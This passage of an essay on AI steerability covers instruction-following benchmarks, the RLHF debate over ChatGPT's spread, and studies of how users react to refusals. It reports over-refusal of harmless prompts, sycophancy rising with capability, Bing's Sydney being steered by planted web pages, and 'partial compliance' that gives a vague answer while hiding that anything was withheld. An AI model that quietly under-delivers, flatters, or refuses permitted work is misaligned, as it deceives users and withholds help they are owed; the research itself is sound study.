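Hard accuracy is a strict measure when a prompt sets several limits, because a response must meet all of them. A model that met each limit 60% of the time, independently, would meet all three limits in a prompt only 22% of the time. Among the 23 open models that Fu and colleagues tested in 2025, the best was Qwen3-14B, with a hard accuracy of 51% and a soft accuracy of 67%. Size did not reliably predict how well a model followed instructions. Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, had a hard accuracy of 44%, compared with 41% for a DeepSeek model with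 70 billion parameters.

Such tests are objective but narrow. Three bullet points of nonsense would pass the example above. Fu and colleagues think limits on format are probably the most common kind that real users set, although bans on commas must be rare.

### When a request changes too much

A program that looks for commas also cannot detect changes the prompt did not ask for. Someone who asks for a more difficult version of a text usually wants the model to leave everything else alone. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured these unrequested changes by having models rewrite news articles, Reddit posts, passages from novels and synopses. They scored each text from 0 to 1 on four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. A request sets a target score for each attribute, and the steering error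 is the distance, in four dimensions, between those targets and the rewritten text's scores.

Two of the attributes are enough to see how this works. Suppose a text starts at 0.4 for difficulty and 0.4 for formality, and the user wants it harder by 0.3 and no more formal. The target is (0.7, 0.4). The model's version lands at (0.6, 0.6), so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.22. Chang and colleagues split the error into two parts:

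- Miscalibration is the error along the direction the user asked for, divided by the size of the requested change. Here it is 0.1 / 0.3, or 0.33.
- Orthogonality, their measure of side effects, is the unrequested change divided by the total change. Here it is 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.71.

Larger models came closer to making the amount of change requested. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects hardly improved, and even Llama 3.3 70B, the best in its family on this measure, had a median of 0.718. The GPT models up to GPT-4.1, DeepSeek's models and Qwen3 showed the same pattern.

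Many side effects matched patterns in ordinary prose. Difficult texts tend to be formal, and when Chang and colleagues asked for a harder text without mentioning formality, the model often made it more formal too. Llama 3.3 70B's median steering error was 0.404 when a request fit this tendency and 0.535 when it went against it, as in a request for a text that was harder to read but less formal. Adding an instruction to change nothing else did not solve the problem.

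Some of these side effects may not bother anyone, and a reader might even think "harder" includes "more formal". Chang and colleagues also sampled requests evenly, so rare combinations counted as much as common ones. This is sensible for measuring how far users can steer a model, but it gives unusual requests more weight than their share of a company's revenue.

They next returned to the unlocking question by having Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weaker models, write four versions of each text and keeping the one with the lowest steering error. The median error of the chosen versions was 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one attempt. The small model could produce accurate rewrites but seldom did so on the first attempt. An ordinary user can't easily exploit this, because someone has to pick the best version, and each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031.

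Reinforcement learning went further, cutting the small model's average steering error from 0.300 to 0.119 in a simpler test with only difficulty and formality. Even the best of 128 attempts by the untrained model averaged 0.210, so this looks more like a new ability than one the model already had.

Yet average side effects did not fall. The paper's results table lists them as 0.147 before training and 0.160 after. (The text gives the later figure as 0.121, but the table lists that number for the best of 128 attempts.) One reason is that the untrained model copied the source text in 13% of cases, and a copy has no side effects. Training also nearly eliminated the difference in side effects between requests that followed the link between difficulty and formality and requests that went against it, but mostly because the model got worse at the first kind. It improved only slightly at the second.

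### Training for reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them by having them imitate worked solutions or by rewarding correct final answers, and neither method necessarily rewards a model for respecting the user's limits. Fu and colleagues tested what happens to those limits by training the same base models in several ways. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B:

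| Training | Hard accuracy on MathIF | Average maths score |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 15.95% | 13.59% |
| Imitating worked solutions | 7.86% | 23.10% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.62% | 32.82% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 10.48% | 28.39% |
| Reinforcement learning with a format bonus | 14.52% | 24.80% |

After training by imitation and then reinforcement learning, the model's average maths score more than doubled, but the number of prompts on which it met every limit fell from 67 to 32 out of 420. This is the study's clearest case of a model becoming more capable but harder to direct.

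The three other models they trained lost much less, never more than nine prompts, and one version gained four. With 420 prompts, differences that small could easily be chance. All four were also base models, which met few of the limits even before this training. However, the researchers saw a drop in ordinary assistants too, with reasoning models scoring lower on IFEval and a similar general test called FollowBench than instruction-trained models built from the same base.

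Adding limits to the prompt also reduced the number of correct solutions for 21 of the 23 models. Qwen3-14B, for example, solved 71% of the problems without limits and 64% with them, and some DeepSeek models lost more than a third of their correct answers.

Fu and colleagues suspected that long reasoning pushes the instruction too far back in the text for the model to give it enough weight. When they forced a small DeepSeek model to keep reasoning, it met fewer limits. When they repeated the limits at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer, Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy rose from 44% to 59%, but its share of correct solutions fell from 70% to 64%. Qwen3-32B had therefore been able to meet many of the limits it broke, since a reminder was enough to make it do so.

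The paper describes the conflict between reasoning and obedience as an inherent trade-off, which goes beyond its evidence. One of its arguments is that models seldom both solved a problem and met all its limits, and more often did only one. That would happen even if the two were unrelated. Qwen3-0.6B solved 32% of the problems that came with limits and met all the limits on 28% of prompts. If these were independent, it would do both on 9% of prompts, only solve the problem on 23%, and only meet the limits on 19%.

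How much instruction-following the models lost for a given gain in maths also varied a good deal with the training. When Fu and colleagues gave the small DeepSeek model further reinforcement learning and allowed answers of up to about 4,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), its average maths score rose from 36% to 40%, and it met all the limits on just one fewer prompt. When they allowed 8,000 tokens, it met all the limits on twelve fewer prompts and its maths score rose no further. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small bonus for marking off the reasoning from the answer kept hard accuracy close to its original level, but maths improved less. The same bonus made little difference to the two models that already specialised in maths.

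Comparing finished models also suggests that developers can reduce the conflict between reasoning well and following limits. When given no limits, Qwen3-14B solved 71% of the problems and a slightly older DeepSeek model of the same size solved 67%. Qwen3-14B met all the limits it was given on 51% of prompts, compared with 39% for the DeepSeek model. The models' training differed in many ways, so the comparison can't show which differences helped.

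The repair was far from complete in late 2025, at least for instructions about the reasoning itself. *ReasonIF* (2025), a study from Together AI and Stanford University, tested whether models followed instructions on matters such as the language, format or length of their reasoning. The open models tested, which included Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, all complied in fewer than 25% of cases, and compliance fell further on harder tasks. This may not matter to someone who reads only the final answer, but it matters more to a developer who wants to limit the length of the reasoning or inspect it for undesirable shortcuts.

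If the main cause is that training rewards correct answers but not following instructions, developers can reward both. A program can check whether a response contains commas as easily as it can check a sum. *ReasonIF* explored a related remedy, fine-tuning on synthetic data to make a model's reasoning follow instructions.

### Are alignment scores just ability scores?

One objection to treating steerability as separate from capability comes from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), who argued in *Safetywashing* that many scores companies present as progress on alignment or safety mostly measure general ability. A company could then train a larger model and advertise it as safer, which they call "safetywashing".

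To test this, they collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They put the results on a common scale and combined them into a single ability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that varies most across the models. The score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then correlated the models' ranking by ability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one reverses the other. A higher safety score always means safer behaviour.

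| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as graded by a language model | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors' votes between two anonymous models | 0.62 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

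For comparison, the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Chatbot Arena therefore tracks ability nearly as well as a typical ability test, and MT-Bench tracks it better. Under the heading of dubious intuitions, Ren and colleagues listed the argument against alignment research that it has become "business alignment", which fits models to preferences about code, summaries and editing. That argument comes close to the narrow claim that customers pay only for obedience, but much of what customers prefer in these tasks is competence.

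Earlier results from Askell and colleagues support part of this. They gave models of different sizes the same long prompt and had contractors compare the answers. The contractors' preference rose steadily with model size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, so people do prefer more capable models when the instructions stay the same. Preference barely changed between 13 and 52 billion parameters, which the researchers attributed to contractors failing to notice the difference.

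All 26 chat models had already had assistant training, though, so the correlations among them don't measure how much that training contributed. InstructGPT is a better test, because labelers strongly preferred it to a GPT-3 model with the same original training, even though the extra training had lowered some ability scores. But Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between ability and MT-Bench scores among base models, and some of the best base models outscored many chat models. A capable enough model can evidently do well on MT-Bench without much assistant training.

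Across Fu and colleagues' 23 models, hard accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.84 with the share of maths problems solved when no limits were set, a measure that involves no votes or judgements of quality. This correlation, calculated from their published scores, is at least as strong as the link Ren and colleagues found for MT-Bench. On its own, it would suggest that instruction-following is the same thing as ability.

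But the same researchers found that extra maths training could make a model follow instructions less well. The two results are compatible because larger size and better general training can improve both maths and instruction-following, while further training on maths alone can improve maths but weaken instruction-following. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B solved 65% of the problems but met all the limits on only 15% of prompts. Qwen3-0.6B, with about a fiftieth of the parameters, solved 41% and met all the limits on 28%. A correlation across models is therefore a poor guide to how a particular kind of training will affect one model.

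An alignment prompt can reverse the effect of model size on toxicity. When Askell and colleagues had models continue a sample of texts without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic continuations. With the prompt, toxicity appeared to fall as size increased. The larger models were better at picking up what the prompt implied, so their added ability made them safer only when they were told how to behave.

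Ability and steerability thus both affect what people prefer, and a high rank on Chatbot Arena doesn't show how much each contributed. In Ren and colleagues' sample, the more capable chat models were also more sycophantic. The correlation was almost the same among base models, at −0.66, so assistant training can't be the whole explanation. A developer who wants a model that will disagree with its user can't rely on making it more capable.

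## Was instruction-following the reason ChatGPT spread?

ChatGPT's growth reflects real users' choices, but it is poor evidence of why they made them. Between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, OpenAI changed the training, the underlying model, the interface and the price, so growth alone can't show which change mattered.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

OpenAI began offering GPT-3 in June 2020 through an API, which let developers send text to the model from their own software. GPT-3 could only continue a text, but users could phrase many tasks as text to be continued. Huyen (2023), an explainer on ChatGPT's training, gives the example of a user who asks for a translation by typing "How are you in French is", which the model may complete with "Comment ça va". In the two and a half years after the API's launch, OpenAI released models that users could prompt with less of this careful phrasing.

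| Date | Release | Training beyond the base model | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3 API | None | Developers |
| January 2021 | Instruction-following models, in beta | Supervised fine-tuning | Developers |
| January 2022 | Instruction-following models become the default | Human examples and feedback | Developers |
| 2022 | text-davinci-002 | Supervised fine-tuning on highly rated outputs | Developers |
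| Late November 2022 | text-davinci-003 | RLHF | Developers |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | RLHF, for conversation | The general public |

The models that customers used differed slightly from those in the InstructGPT paper. OpenAI wrote in a footnote to its January 2022 announcement that the deployed models used a "slightly different training method". The labelers' judgments therefore apply only approximately to OpenAI's products.

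The last two API models differed in how OpenAI used human judgements. For text-davinci-002, OpenAI fine-tuned on the model outputs that people rated highest. For text-davinci-003, it used a reward model and PPO, as in the InstructGPT paper. These details come from OpenAI's index of its models, as reported in comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), an essay by former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. OpenAI also warned in the index that models trained by the same method might have had different data, so comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

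OpenAI's customers had been able to use instruction-following models for 22 months before ChatGPT appeared, and had received them by default for ten. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT*, one participant thought that GPT-3 could already do most of what ChatGPT did, especially after InstructGPT, but that it "took more intentional wrangling". Another considered text-davinci-003 effectively the same as ChatGPT, and found it a bit better than text-davinci-002 on a set of trivia questions.

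### How many people used it?

The best-known figure for ChatGPT's growth, 100 million monthly users in January 2023, is an estimate by the Swiss bank UBS, not OpenAI's own. UBS based it on data from the web analytics firm Similarweb, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023).

| Period | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| First five days | 1 million users | Statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive |
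| End of December 2022 | 57 million users | UBS estimate |
| January 2023 | 100 million monthly users | UBS estimate |
| Two months after launch | Over 30 million users | Two unnamed people with knowledge of the figures |
| July 2025 | 700 million weekly users | Paper by OpenAI staff and outside economists |

Fortune (2023) and other outlets repeated the first figure. The second appears in ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), which adds that TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million monthly users and Instagram about two and a half years. Even the UBS estimate varies between reports. Wodecki's *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (2023) put it at 123 million.

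The lower count of 30 million comes from Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, whose two informants also put traffic at roughly 5 million visits a day. UBS had estimated 13 million different visitors a day. The outside estimates were about three times the inside ones on both measures, perhaps partly because web analytics can count one person's phone and laptop as two visitors. The record holds even on the lower count, since ChatGPT passed 30 million users in two months and Instagram needed nearly a year to reach its first 10 million.

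Using OpenAI's own records, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) reported in *How People Use ChatGPT* that by July 2025 people were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 per weekly user. Curiosity can't easily explain such heavy use so long after the 2022 launch, though it might explain a busy first month. However, OpenAI had replaced the underlying model several times by then, so the later growth also reflects abilities that the 2022 version lacked.

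### What OpenAI expected

OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to spread as it did. *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven's 2023 oral history in MIT Technology Review, describes a launch "with zero fanfare" by a company with few expectations. Sandhini Agarwal, who works on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that people there viewed ChatGPT as a "research preview". It was a more polished version of a two-year-old technology, and they mainly wanted public feedback to help fix its flaws. Liam Fedus, an OpenAI scientist, said they had not wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance".

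Some OpenAI employees doubted that ChatGPT would interest anyone. They used the newest systems every day and, according to Khaleej Times, thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring.

This testimony makes a marketing campaign an unlikely cause. It also makes a sudden jump in the model's ability less likely, because the people best placed to notice one didn't think they had made it. It is less clear what the testimony implies about instruction-following. OpenAI had watched developers use instruction-following models for almost two years and still expected little, which suggests that the training alone had not produced comparable demand. But OpenAI's staff were experts at prompting and could get good work out of a model that was hard to direct, so they may have underestimated how useful an easier one would be to everyone else.

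### Other products with some of the same features

At least six things could have caused ChatGPT's success: training to follow instructions, training on dialogue, a stronger base model, the chat window, free access, and fewer embarrassing outputs. Several other products from the same period had some of these but not others. Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot a few months before ChatGPT came out, and Galactica, a model for scientific text, the same month. Character.AI let people talk to invented characters. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. The chatbot, known by its internal name, Sydney, soon became notorious for hostile and erratic replies.

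| Product | Further training | Chat window | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | Supervised, on highly rated outputs | No | Developers used it; no mass audience |
| BlenderBot | Dialogue | Yes | Flopped |
| Galactica | No RLHF | No | Meta withdrew it after three days |
| Character.AI | Role-play dialogue; RLHF uncertain | Yes | Impressed its users |
| Bing's Sydney | Uncertain, perhaps no RLHF | Yes | Hostile replies; Microsoft kept it running with limits |
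| ChatGPT | RLHF, for conversation | Yes | Over 30 million users in two months |

Training a model to follow instructions was not enough by itself to make it spread, since text-davinci-002 had that training and remained a developers' tool. A later model, text-davinci-003, was trained more like ChatGPT but came out only days before it, so nobody can know how widely text-davinci-003 would have spread without a chat window and a free public page.

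A free chat window was not enough either. Meta's BlenderBot had one, and the public could also try Galactica for free. One commenter under Christiano's essay argued that ChatGPT's appeal over earlier models came from its convenient, free chat interface, and guessed that a base model with imitation and clever prompts would have impressed a typical journalist or investor about as much. BlenderBot counts against the first claim but not the second, because it ran on a different and probably weaker model. So the chat interface may have mattered a great deal, provided that the model behind it was good.

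Character.AI is the best evidence that a product can succeed without RLHF, though the evidence is weak. Another commenter wrote that people seemed impressed with it, and that most of its characters' information about themselves appeared to come from prompts and fine-tuning on role-play dialogue. But the commenter acknowledged that the company might have used RLHF too, to keep the characters consistent. Games and role-play also make up only 0.4% of messages to ChatGPT, according to Chatterji and colleagues, so what pleases people on Character.AI may not explain much about why they adopted a general assistant.

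ChatGPT kept growing even though it always produced some embarrassing outputs and, as Khaleej Times reported, users soon found ways around some of its safety features. Meta's withdrawal of Galactica shows that bad outputs can end a product, but Meta made that decision after three days, too soon to tell whether the public would have kept using it.

### Christiano and Habryka on RLHF

The fullest argument about why ChatGPT spread took place in early 2023 in the comments under Christiano's essay. He had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021 and for part of that time led the team applying it to language models. Some people concerned with AI safety believed this work had done harm by making AI systems more useful and profitable, which sped up the development of dangerous ones.

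Christiano answered that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that cruder techniques could fix many of the obvious problems. He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes would stay painful and the public would resist new ones.

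Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that he was "very confused" by this so soon after ChatGPT's success. He argued that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that it probably caused most of the success. For two years he had been telling people that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. Surprisingly, Habryka, a critic of RLHF, considered it very profitable, while one of its pioneers considered it commercially minor.

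Christiano replied that the difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 was real but modest, judging by head-to-head comparisons he had seen. He gave more weight to OpenAI's decisions to train ChatGPT to converse with users, where the earlier models were meant for developers, and to make it much easier to access. People who hadn't noticed how good language models had become then found out all at once, and the news spread. He wrote, "I think the effect would have been very similar" with supervised training on good dialogues instead of RLHF. He added that the underlying models had improved significantly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the family behind ChatGPT, so RLHF was far from the only difference.

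Much of this disagreement arises because Habryka was comparing a trained assistant with a base model, while Christiano was comparing RLHF with another way of training an assistant. One commenter noticed that inconsistent use of the term "RLHF" added to the confusion. Some people used it only for PPO with a reward model, and others for any reinforcement learning on human ratings, which on that commenter's reading included the method behind text-davinci-002. Even if Christiano is right that RLHF was replaceable, ease of direction could still have been essential to ChatGPT, because supervised training on good dialogues also makes a model easier to direct.

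The evidence on RLHF versus supervised training is mixed. In the InstructGPT experiment, labelers preferred the RLHF model to a supervised model of the same size in 73% of comparisons, which is hard to reconcile with "nearly as well". But OpenAI had fine-tuned that supervised model on people's example answers, whereas text-davinci-002 also learned from highly rated outputs. Users' impressions differed too. One commenter, who had seen unimpressive results from small Turing tests on text-davinci-002, found ChatGPT qualitatively better at dialogue on the day it came out. Another rated ChatGPT about equal to text-davinci-003, but "much more annoying".

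Habryka's most practical argument was that getting the same behaviour from supervised examples would have been much more laborious, and that it would have been harder to stop the model from saying controversial things, which he called the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought their biggest problem was that the underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5, and BlenderBot's failure fits either explanation.

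### Would others have done it anyway?

Even if RLHF was worth a great deal to OpenAI, the early research on it deserves less credit, or blame, if others would soon have done the same work. Christiano had no doubt that they would have. His team worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially, and he expected others would have taken it up once it did. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who wanted to make useful things, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good.

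Habryka did not find Schulman a convincing example. Schulman cared about safety, and Habryka guessed that a forceful argument about commercial side effects would have dissuaded him. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations that Christiano had not influenced. At the time he knew of no capabilities-focused lab other than OpenAI that had set up its own RLHF training. He did not count Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

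He also argued that if RLHF was such an obvious step, somebody should have taken it during the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The gap was actually nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. But OpenAI was already selling instruction-following models trained with supervised learning, such as text-davinci-002. If these worked nearly as well, as Christiano believed, other companies had little reason to hurry to adopt RLHF.

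Christiano volunteered that most of the research meant to follow RLHF, such as having models debate each other to help a human judge, worked poorly on models of GPT-3's size and only later began to work. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his early start, since researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else.

### The $10 billion estimate

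Habryka guessed that the damage from ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He meant money across the whole industry, and expected most of it to be spending inside Google and by other companies. OpenAI's $10 billion deal with Microsoft, which MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) reported, is a separate figure.

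Christiano at first found this "totally unreasonable". He objected that if events of similar importance, such as the invention of transformers, the founding of OpenAI and Google's early caution, each got as much credit, their effects would add up to many times the investment they were meant to explain.

Habryka based his estimate on total investment in AI in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion. He guessed that this might vary by about half from year to year, and that half of the variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on whether particular products took off. ChatGPT would need to account for 8% to 20% of that amount to be worth $10 billion, which he thought was about right for the biggest AI product in years. A third commenter thought the investment totals were too high, calculating that if four large technology companies each invested $50 billion, with two dollars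 of capital for every dollar of salary, each would have to hire about 55,000 people at $300,000 a year.

Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka defined investment, he was probably happy to accept an increase of 2% to 5%. He also corrected the arithmetic in Habryka's favour. When causes are independent, their variances (the squares of their typical deviations) add up, not their dollar amounts. If investment typically deviates by $100 billion, there is room for a hundred independent causes worth $10 billion each, because 100 × 10² = 100².

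They still disagreed about how much ChatGPT's release had sped up AI, and both said their estimates were guesses. Christiano estimated that it had brought forward artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly towards that goal and feared a race between large companies.

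Habryka also raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% after reading a Reuters report that UBS estimated it had 100 million users. That was about three times the number insiders reported that month, although the lower count would also have been striking.

In a footnote added much later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, or perhaps a few days in all. He still believed that people overestimated how much RLHF changes a system's behaviour compared with the training that would have replaced it.

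### Sydney as a test case

A few weeks into the exchange, Bing's chatbot, Sydney, seemed to provide the missing comparison. Simon Willison, a software developer, quoted a speculative explanation by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, for why Sydney was so different from ChatGPT. Branwen suggested that OpenAI had licensed an advanced model to Microsoft but withheld its RLHF training and the years of user feedback behind that training. He thought Microsoft had then rushed the chatbot out to get ahead of Google.

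Habryka took this as support for his view. If Gwern was right, Sydney had the next best training after RLHF, and it had turned out "economically unviable". A weak base model doesn't explain that result, because Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the new Bing ran on GPT-4, a stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT at its launch.

Commenters in the thread soon offered other explanations for Sydney's behaviour. One argued that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, noting that Sydney repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, though neither had RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages for it to find to steer its behaviour. ChatGPT could not search at launch, so it could not be steered this way. Habryka conceded that poor data was a plausible cause but remained sceptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney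 with supervised training alone, Sydney would still make much worse errors than ChatGPT.

The comparison depends on a guess about how Microsoft trained Sydney. "Economically unviable" was also Habryka's judgement, not a measured result, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations instead of withdrawing the product. Sydney is good evidence that a strong model in a chat window can behave badly enough to embarrass its owner, but it tells us little about RLHF in particular.

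Another commenter suggested a way to reconcile the two sides, but called the guess "pretty uninformed". RLHF might do little to improve a model's good answers and more to prevent bad ones. Companies decide whether to release a product largely by how well they can prevent bad answers, so a technique could seem to make little difference in ordinary use and still determine which products reach the public. Someone replied that this depends on the use, because a person who generates five answers and picks the best can ignore the worst.

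### What people ask ChatGPT to do

If people came to ChatGPT because it was easy to direct, they should be making requests that depend on that. Chatterji and colleagues classified one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 onwards, using language models so that no person had to read the messages. The sample excludes business accounts, logged-out users, people who said they were under 18, and people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training.

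"How People Use ChatGPT" divides messages by what the user wanted. About 49% were "asking" for information or advice, 40% were "doing", where the user wanted the model to produce something, and the remaining 11% were "expressing", with no request. Among work messages, "doing" was the most common type at about 56%, and nearly three quarters of those were writing tasks.

The importance of steerability is clearest in writing tasks. About two thirds of writing messages asked ChatGPT to edit, criticise, summarise or translate text that the user supplied. In such requests, unrequested changes of the kind that Chang and colleagues measured can spoil the result, even if the model making them is more knowledgeable.

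Questions need instruction-following too, but mainly to get the model to attempt an answer. The answer's value then depends on whether it is right and suits the person asking, which takes ability and truthfulness. A request for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times, which the researchers count as seeking information, has one correct answer, whereas a training plan, which they count as practical guidance, has to fit what the runner has told the model. Together with writing, these two categories made up nearly 80% of use, while programming accounted for only 4.2%.

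Chatterji and colleagues also found that "asking" was growing faster than "doing" and got better ratings, both from users and from a program that estimates satisfaction. This is a reason to think an assistant's usefulness involves more than obeying detailed commands. People increasingly use ChatGPT as an adviser, a role that requires more than following the literal request.

But these figures describe a later and much broader public than the one that made ChatGPT famous. The classified messages begin 18 months after the launch. Among active users whose first names have a clear gender association, the share with typically masculine names fell from about 80% in the first few months to 48% by June 2025. Between June 2024 and June 2025, total use grew almost sixfold, from 451 million to 2.6 billion messages a day, and the share unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. Most of that shift came from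 existing users changing their habits. The first users may have come for different reasons, including the fun of seeing a computer write a poem.

### Causes that depended on each other

There may be no single answer to what share of ChatGPT's success was due to instruction-following. Christiano objected that Habryka's method would assign more credit than there was success to explain. A commenter replied with the example of two founders, neither of whom would have started their company without the other. Each is therefore responsible for the whole company, and their shares add up to 200%.

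A product's popularity can also depend on two things at once, so that removing either one loses most of its users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an instruction-trained model in a free chat window attracts 100 million people, a base model in the same window attracts 10 million, and the trained model on a developers' API attracts 1 million. Dropping the training then loses 90 million users, and dropping the window loses 99 million. These losses add up to 189 million, more than the original 100 million, because most users are counted in both. Someone who studies only the training or only the window will therefore conclude that it explains nearly all of the product's popularity.

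The history of the real products fits this pattern, though we can't get the numbers from it. Developers had instruction-following models for 22 months without a response like the one to ChatGPT, so being easy to direct was not enough. The change of access in November 2022 best explains why the growth began when it did, but that doesn't mean the public would have accepted any model in the same window. Most newcomers would not have written worked examples to get an answer from GPT-3, and they would have quickly left a chatbot that answered the moon-landing question with four more questions.

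However, OpenAI could have hidden the worked examples from users by placing them in a long prompt before every conversation, as Askell and colleagues did in 2021. That would have been cheaper than RLHF and might have achieved some of the same effect. The case that instruction-following helped ChatGPT spread is therefore much stronger than the case that RLHF did, since RLHF was one of several ways to make a model follow instructions.

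ChatGPT's growth is much less informative about the other parts of alignment. OpenAI released it partly to find its flaws, and people adopted it before those flaws were fixed. Users may have wanted more accurate answers or firmer limits on what it would help with, but no rival offered the same abilities with either improvement, so their choice of ChatGPT can't show how much they valued accuracy or limits.

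## Do refusals cost a product its users?

An assistant can't both obey a harmful request and protect other people. InstructGPT usually obeyed such requests, but later assistants decline many of them. Researchers have measured how people vote on refusals, how they rate them, and whether they continue the conversation afterward.

### Votes against refusals

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied 49,938 votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose between two anonymous models' answers or declare a tie. Each vote was on a single exchange. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which labelled the rest. The classifier was correct on 88% of the answers held back for testing.

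A model makes an ethical refusal because of safety, law or propriety, and a technical refusal because it lacks the information or tools to do the task. When it adds a disclaimer, it states a reservation but attempts the task anyway.

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
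| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Nearly a third of votes are ties, so the baseline win rate is 36%, not 50%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers. After adjusting for which models were competing and for the length and relevance of their answers, Pasch still found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 points, compared with 21 for a technical one. Ethical disclaimers did surprisingly well, partly because they often faced outright refusals. Against ordinary answers, they won 27% of votes.

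These figures mix refusals of harmful requests with refusals of harmless ones, called over-refusals. To separate them, Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text for hate, violence, illegal activity and similar content. The tool flagged only 30% of them. The other 70% included many jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 11% of votes on flagged prompts and 7% on unflagged ones. Leaving out ties, voters went against the refusal about 80% of the time on flagged prompts and 89% on unflagged ones. Refusals did comparatively well on prompts about illegal activity, but voters still went against them 69% of the time.

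Pasch concludes that people accept a refusal more readily when the request is clearly inappropriate. But the competing model was probably also more likely to refuse such a request, and the comparison doesn't adjust for that. A refusal would tie more often, and win more often, against another refusal than against a full answer. So voters may be no more tolerant of justified refusals than of other refusals.

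Voting also costs nothing, and some of Chatbot Arena's visitors presumably type a prompt just to see which model will refuse it.

### Explaining a refusal, or hiding it

Pasch's voters saw whatever refusals the models happened to produce. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) prepared the responses in advance so that they could vary them. They recruited 480 people in the United States, and each rated eight responses. For each response, participants received a neutral question and a motive to imagine having for asking it. One question asked for classic jokes, and participants imagined being either a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or someone looking for jokes to use against a group of people.

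The responses were of five kinds:

- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal that pointed to a safer, related topic
- partial compliance, a vague or incomplete answer that gives no sign of holding anything back
- a full answer

Participants liked full answers best, whichever motive they had been given. Partial compliance came second, lowering ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals that gave a reason or suggested another topic fell between partial compliance and flat refusal. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in earlier user studies, where people generally preferred explanations and alternatives to a bare denial. The results also fit the Arena votes, where an increase of one standard deviation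 in the length of an ethical refusal went with a win rate 9 points higher.

The success of partial compliance is awkward for anyone who wants an assistant to be honest as well as harmless. Zheng and colleagues write that it creates an "illusion of compliance", and some participants may have liked it because they didn't notice that anything was missing. The participants also had no real use for the answers. A user who needed one would soon find it too vague to act on, and might then trust the assistant less than if it had refused openly.

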